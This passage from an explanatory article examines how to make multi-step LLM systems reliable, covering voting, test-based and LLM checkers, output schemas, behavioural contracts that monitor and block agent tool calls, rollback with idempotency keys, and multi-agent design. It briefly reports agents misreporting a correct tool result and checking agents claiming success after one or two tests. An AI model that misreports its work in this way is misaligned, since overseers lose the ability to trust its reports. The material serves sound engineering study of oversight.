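With *p* = 0.99 and a margin of *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps. Each extra vote of margin makes this about 99 times less likely, so a longer task needs only a slightly larger margin. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, a task of 1,000 steps needs a margin of 3, a million steps need 4, and a billion need 6. The number of calls per step is close to the margin, so the total number of calls for a task of *s* steps grows as *s* ln *s*, slightly faster than the number of steps.

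Voting works only if the steps are small. A call that made 500 moves at once would have to get all 500 right to cast a useful vote, and two calls with different mistakes wouldn't agree. By the paper's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, such calls would cost roughly 150 times as much per move as calls that make one move each.

The system also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was about 0.1% for most answers but about 10% for those longer than about 700 tokens. Since long answers were rare, discarding them barely changed the average accuracy. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A program that repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them let more of these double errors through.

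Some shared errors remained. One move took 18 votes because several calls misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The position did not seem unusual. If the misreading had been slightly more common than the correct reading, enough extra votes would have made the error almost certain.

The whole run finished without a mistake, but one perfect run is limited evidence about the next. A million correct steps show with 95% confidence that the error rate per step is below about 3 in a million, and at a rate of 3 in a million another run would almost certainly fail. The votes converged about as fast as the formula predicted, which is better evidence that the result is repeatable.

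This puzzle has several features that most work lacks. A few numbers describe its whole state, so each call's prompt can include everything it needs from earlier steps. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, which makes votes easy to count, whereas two good notes about a kettle will probably differ in wording. The prompt also included the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could have solved the puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out a known plan, and leave open how well the approach would work when a model must also make the plan.

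They began this work with multiplication. Agents repeatedly split a problem into two simpler ones, voted on how to split it, solved the pieces, and voted again on the results. As the required number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% on test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is less regular than the puzzle because the agents have to find the steps themselves, but it still has exact answers and known ways to divide the work.

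### Checkers that run something and checkers that read

A good checker can pick out a right answer that only one attempt in fifty produces, but a vote can't. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one right attempt keeps growing as attempts are added, while the share solved by majority voting levels off well below it. For a program, the checker can be a set of tests or a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. For a formal proof, it can be a program that verifies every step.

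These checkers differ in how much a pass proves. Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and code that passes its tests can fail on other inputs. A proof checker covers every case of a statement, but somebody still has to confirm that it is the statement they meant.

False passes limit the value of repeated attempts. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and the tests pass every right program and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the accepted program is right with probability

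*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* = 0.1, 91% of accepted programs are right on a task the model solves half the time, but only 17% are right on a task it solves 2% of the time. Easy tasks typically finish within about two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most passes are false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when a wrong program counts against the system, further attempts soon bring little benefit and then do harm. The harm is greatest for weak models, because their wrong programs also pass more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed this link between accuracy and false passes on three sets of programming problems.

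Tests can also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild software. While preparing it, the researchers found 28 defects in their own checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work and two of which accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. They could at least find and correct each defect, and a corrected test gives the same result every time on a deterministic program.

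LLM judges, which read an answer instead of running it, can share errors with the models they grade. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and it also marks down models that are more accurate than it is.

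Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and letting the judges debate lowered accuracy. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one model to attack mathematical arguments written with another, but warns that an argument that survives may still be wrong, since both models may accept the same flawed step.

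Even a good detector improves accuracy only if the system has a better answer to replace the one it rejects. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), the best way of using two automatic checkers raised a model's accuracy on 1,319 questions from 27.8% to 29.0%, a gain that could be due to chance.

In the refund pipeline, ordinary code that checks the 60-day rule won't make a model's mistakes about dates, but a second model call that checks the customer's email for a recall may overlook the letter for the same reason the first call did.

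## Which design practices contain the damage?

If a second model call can miss the recall letter for the same reason as the first, the shop also needs protections that don't depend on a model detecting the problem. It can restrict what the calls may write, check their decisions against written rules, give some of their work to ordinary code, and prepare for actions that turn out to be wrong.

### Fixed formats

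A component can output JSON instead of prose, following a *schema* in which the programmer gives each field a name and a type, such as a date or a yes/no value. Constrained decoding rules out every next token that would break the schema, so the model can't produce a malformed field.

For the kettle email, the extraction call might produce this:

```
{
  "item": "kettle",
  "purchase_date": "2026-03-02",
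  "request_date": "2026-05-14",
  "recalled": false,
  "request": "refund"
}
```

Every field is there and has the right type, but the customer has a recall letter, so "false" is wrong. The schema has arguably made things worse, because it requires true or false even when the call overlooks the letter. A prose note would have left the recall out, whereas this one denies it. Adding a "not stated" option would at least avoid forcing a guess. The shop could also require the call to quote the customer's words about the recall, and use ordinary code to check that the quotation is in the email. That would catch an invented recall but not an overlooked one.

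Narasimhan measured how often correctly formatted model output also leads to the right result. Two large models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, filled in a JSON form describing a search of a program's code. Each produced a valid form in all 60 of its trials, but the forms led to the right result in only 58.3% and 55.0% of trials. Two small models produced a usable form in 65.0% and 53.3% of trials. Constrained decoding would probably have fixed most of the unusable forms, but even the usable ones gave the right result only 54% and 66% of the time.

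### Contracts

Ordinary code can check output that follows a fixed format. In *design by contract*, an established method for conventional software, a programmer specifies preconditions that must be true before a module runs and postconditions that must be true afterwards. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses an adaptation of this method for agents, in which contracts also contain conditions that must hold at every step, limits on tools and spending, and recovery actions. A single violation of a *hard* condition breaks the contract, but an agent may violate a *soft* one if it recovers within a set number of steps. Because an agent's outputs vary, its contract guarantees compliance only with a stated minimum probability.

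LLM components also differ from conventional software in that many different outputs can be right. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) addresses this with contracts that define a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to someone else.

A contract for the shop's refund decision might look like this:

| Clause | Kind | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
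| The input contains both dates and a recall status | Precondition | Code |
| The recall status agrees with the customer's email | Precondition | A model or a person |
| The shop hasn't already refunded this order | Precondition | Code |
| The decision is "refund", "refuse", "ask the customer" or "pass to staff" | Postcondition | Code |
| After 60 days, the decision is "refund" only if the item was recalled | Postcondition | Code |
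| After 60 days, the decision isn't "refuse" if the recall status is "not stated" | Postcondition | Code |
| The stated reason follows from the handbook | Postcondition | A model or a person |
| The refund is at most the price in the order database | Limit | Code |

The harness can run the code checks on every request. If the extraction call leaves out the recall status, the pipeline now stops with a visible error instead of silently sending a refusal. But if the status is "false", as in the JSON above, every check that code can do will pass and the customer still gets a refusal. The checks guarantee that the decision fits the recorded facts, but those facts may not match the email. The limit on the amount caps the shop's loss on a refund even when the decision to pay is wrong.

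Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built ContrAgent, which can also check the order of actions, such as whether an approval comes before a refund. It turns each contract into a machine with a fixed set of states, which follows the agent's tool calls and can block a call before it runs. The checks don't use a model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with LLM judges and other safeguards, and each check was orders of magnitude faster.

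ContrAgent also separates what the agent must do from what it may assume. In an example from the paper, the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming a policy service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service fails, the verdict is a broken assumption rather than a mistake by the agent, which makes the fault easier to locate. But all the tests are simple comparisons of numbers, fields and text patterns, so they could detect the word "recall" in an email without being able to tell a recall letter from an email that says "I don't recall the exact date".

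Rules that forbid an action are easier to enforce than rules that require one. If a rule forbids payments without approval, ContrAgent can block the payment call that would break it. If a rule requires a confirmation email for every refund, the agent could still send the email at any later step, so a violation is certain only when the run ends.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the system checks a formal proof before it accepts an agent's request. A contract defines which system states comply. Such a contract could rule out two refunds for one order, but it couldn't establish that a kettle was recalled unless the system's state included a reliable record of recalls.

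Even if every component has a contract, the reliability of the whole system is hard to calculate. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the usual assumption that components fail independently, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both broke their contracts in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for one agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company did not detectably reduce it further. A backup agent that runs on the same model may therefore add little protection.

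Without assuming that stages fail independently, the guarantee can be very weak, since four stages that each comply 75% of the time might never all comply in the same run. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often stages comply together and calculating the lowest overall compliance rate consistent with those measurements. In one four-stage dataset, this gave a guaranteed minimum of 25%, which rose to 41% with more joint measurements.

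In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues used an LLM to assess which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. The LLM judged that a contract fixing the task's goal and limits at the start would have done so in 67% of the runs, and that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents ignored would have done so in 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages don't show how many failures the controls would have prevented.

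### Giving work to ordinary code

Some of the contract's clauses leave almost nothing to judgment, so the shop could apply the 60-day rule in code and drop that model call.

Narasimhan's April 2026 study tested this idea on 20 questions about the code of two Java programs. The analysis tool Joern converts a program into a graph, which people search with a specialised query language. The study compared three ways for a model to answer a request such as "trace how user input reaches the database query in processOrder".

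In the most constrained design, the model fills in a short form. For this request, the model specifies a search that follows data from a parameter of processOrder to a call named "execute". The model still has to supply that name, which Java programs typically use for calls that send database queries. Ordinary code, which the researcher had unit-tested, then turns the form into a Joern query.

In the agent design, the model has five tools, including one that finds methods and one that traces data. For up to ten steps, it picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It then writes an answer. In the remaining design, the model writes the Joern query itself.

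| Design, with Qwen 2.5 72B | Right result |
|---|---|
| Agent chooses its own tool calls | 25.0% |
| Model writes the query | 43.3% |
| Model fills in a form, code writes the query | 58.3% |

The agent used about eight times as many tokens on average as the form-based design and ran out of steps in 8 of 60 trials. It also sometimes got a correct result from a tool and then misreported it. The form-based design solved 13 of the 20 tasks at least once. The agent solved six of those 13 and no others, so adding it as a fallback would not have increased the number of tasks solved.

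The comparison is somewhat biased towards the form. The agent answered in text, which is harder to match against Joern's output, although a more lenient comparison raised its score only to 35.0%. More importantly, the form and the code behind it covered every task in the benchmark. This design couldn't have handled a question that didn't fit the form, while an agent might still have answered it. The models are also old, and a newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes in choosing tools. The result supports using code where a builder can list the kinds of request in advance, but it doesn't show that agents are a bad choice for open-ended work.

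The refund rule fits that description. Code could make the decision and fill in a standard reply, leaving models to extract the facts and handle unusual cases. The same facts would then always lead to the same decision, but the code would cover only the exceptions somebody had programmed. The extraction call would remain the weak point, and repeating it and voting on the results would remove only the errors that the calls don't share.

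### Undoing and repeating actions

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, including its conversation and plan. If something goes wrong, the harness can restore the last checkpoint and let the agent continue from there, which is called a *rollback*.

A refund agent might save a checkpoint, tell the payment service to send the customer £40, and crash before it records the payment. When the harness restores the checkpoint, the agent's context doesn't mention the payment, so the agent pays again even though the customer already has the money. Wang and colleagues warn that restored agents can repeat payments in this way, citing two studies from 2026.

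Payment services have long used *idempotency keys* to prevent duplicate payments. Each request carries a key that stays the same if the sender retries, and the service ignores any request whose key it has already processed. This works when a program resends exactly the same request, but a model writes the request anew, and the wording may change from "Refund for recalled kettle, order 1182" to "Order 1182: kettle recall refund". If the software calculates the key from the text, the two requests have different keys and the service pays the refund twice.

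The harness should therefore create the key from something that doesn't vary, such as the order number and the item, and store it where a rollback won't affect it before sending the request. The customer then gets at most one payment for the kettle, however often the agent tries. This doesn't help if the model enters the wrong order number or if the payment should never have happened. The shop would then need *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking for the money back. Some actions have no good compensation. For example, an email that promises a refund stays in the customer's inbox. It is safer to put such actions at the end of a run, after all the checks, and to have a person approve the expensive ones. Many companies already take similar precautions by keeping runs short and reviewing the results.

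Rollback can also fail when no outside system is involved. Wang and colleagues' LLM annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed it again. Even in the 35 runs, something other than the checkpoint would first have had to detect the error. The study doesn't show how often agents repeat payments, because none of its runs affected an outside system.

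### The study of 150 incidents

Programmers of large conventional systems use several other protections. A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. A *quality gate* tests an output before a user receives it. *Isolation* limits which other components a failing one can affect. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reported large benefits from these practices in AI systems.

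Paul and Nandy began with 150 incident reports from open-source projects and anonymised companies. They sorted the failures into 23 types in five categories, according to whether the problem concerned retrieving documents, generating text, using tools, coordinating components or connecting them. They then gave a percentage for each practice:

| Practice | Reported benefit |
|---|---|
| Typed interfaces (fixed message formats) | 92% fewer failures at interfaces |
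| Circuit breakers | 89% less spread of failures between components |
| Semantic validators (checks on a message's meaning) | 81% of silent problems between components caught |
| Quality gates | 73% of silent declines in quality caught before users were affected |
| Isolation | 64% fewer parts of the system affected |

Systems with at least three of the practices also recovered from failures 71% faster than systems with only basic monitoring. No single practice shortened recovery by more than 40%.

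According to the abstract, the percentages for individual practices come from fault injection on one system with six components. The title suggests that they come from 150 real incidents, but those mainly supplied the list of failure types. The results of fault injection depend on which faults are injected. Suppose a circuit breaker contains 99% of crashes but never reacts to a plausible wrong message. It will contain 89% of the injected faults if 90% of them are crashes, but only about 50% if half are. Paul and Nandy's abstract and slides don't include the mix of faults, the number of trials or any margin of error.

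The recovery times come from what the slides call "matched incident cohorts", which compare similar incidents in systems with and without the practices. The slides don't explain the matching. A team that installs three protections probably also has more staff and better monitoring, so it would recover faster anyway.

The percentages are therefore weak evidence for forecasting results or choosing between practices, especially since they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' much smaller result is better evidence because they described the faults and reran matching cases. They found that checking evidence for completeness fixed about a third of the failures they retested. In the refund pipeline, a circuit breaker would never react to the missing recall letter, because no component reports an error.

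The talk describes a system that answered questions from retrieved documents and got worse for 11 days before anyone noticed. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong and missing results, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59. Someone had rebuilt the search index in a way that changed how it compared documents, so the search returned irrelevant ones and the model wrote confident wrong answers from them. Each component passed its health checks throughout. Running a fixed set of questions with known answers through the whole system every day would probably have exposed the problem much sooner.

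### Should builders split the work at all?

All of these practices assume that a system has several components. In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice, one day apart, on whether to build systems that way. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay by its co-founder Walden Yan. Yan warned that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems" (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). The next day, Anthropic described a team of agents that did far better than a single agent.

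Yan's main example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and another draws a bird that doesn't match it. The essay's first principle, according to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, is to share whole traces rather than single messages. This gives both agents the full context, but agents that work at the same time still can't see each other's choices. Yan argues that every action contains implicit decisions, for instance about style or unusual cases, and that these will conflict.

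Cognition's alternative was to run agents in sequence, with each one reading everything that earlier agents had done. In a session described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan acknowledged that long tasks eventually produce more history than a model can read, and said Cognition had trained a separate model to compress it. Compression can lose details too, so this design only partly avoids the handoff problem.

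Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test, a relative gain equivalent to rising from 40% to about 76%. When asked to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

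The comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the team also did more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents. On a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. When Tran and Kiela allowed single calls and teams the same amount of reasoning, the single call usually did at least as well. But a team can be a practical way to use more tokens, since one agent can fit only a limited amount of text into its context.

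The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic conceded that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does, and that tasks where all agents need the same context are poorly suited to multi-agent systems. Subagents that only read can duplicate or contradict one another, but they can't break one another's work as agents editing the same program can. Anthropic's agents still needed careful instructions. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question, according to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison (2025). Each subagent needed a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, which amount to an informal contract.

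Both companies have since taken more moderate positions. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, repeats the company's advice to start simple and reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. Multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks. Anthropic still recommends several agents when irrelevant text would clutter one agent's context, when parts of a task can run in parallel, or when the parts need different tools or instructions.

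The guide also advises builders to divide work by the information it requires rather than by type of activity. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the information behind the code's design. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic makes an exception for an agent that only checks results, since it can run tests without the history of the work, but warns that such agents often report success after one or two tests.

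Cognition (2026) announced in April that it now uses several agents for some jobs. It says that a narrower class of system works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes Cognition's setup, in which one agent writes code and another reviews it, finding an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and they don't include false alarms or a comparison with the coding agent reviewing its own work.

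The reviewer deliberately doesn't receive the coding agent's history, which seems to contradict the advice to share everything. Cognition's reasons are that models do worse with long contexts and that, without the history, the reviewer has to work out afresh what the code does. The reviewer can read the code itself, so it doesn't rely on a summary. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

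Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large projects among other agents, each on its own virtual computer. The separate computers stop the agents from overwriting one another's files, but the agents can still make incompatible decisions, and Cognition says it is still improving how they share context. The company dismisses looser networks of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction.

Anthropic has tested parallel coding on a larger scale, with 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, they wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, but its output ran less efficiently than that of a standard compiler with optimisations switched off. A single unfinished piece of work can also block all 16 agents, according to the slides. A compiler is a favourable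 case because a program can test whether the compiled code runs correctly.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* calls it an open question how many other jobs can be split this way, but says that most economically important tasks can probably be divided into parts that need little shared context.

The refund pipeline's four calls instead divide the work by activity, and they all depend on the same email and the same handbook page. If both fit in one prompt, a single call could read them together and fill in the form, and ordinary code could apply the rule. That call might still overlook the recall letter, but its prompt would contain both the letter and the exception. No call in the original pipeline has both unless the builder re-grounds it.
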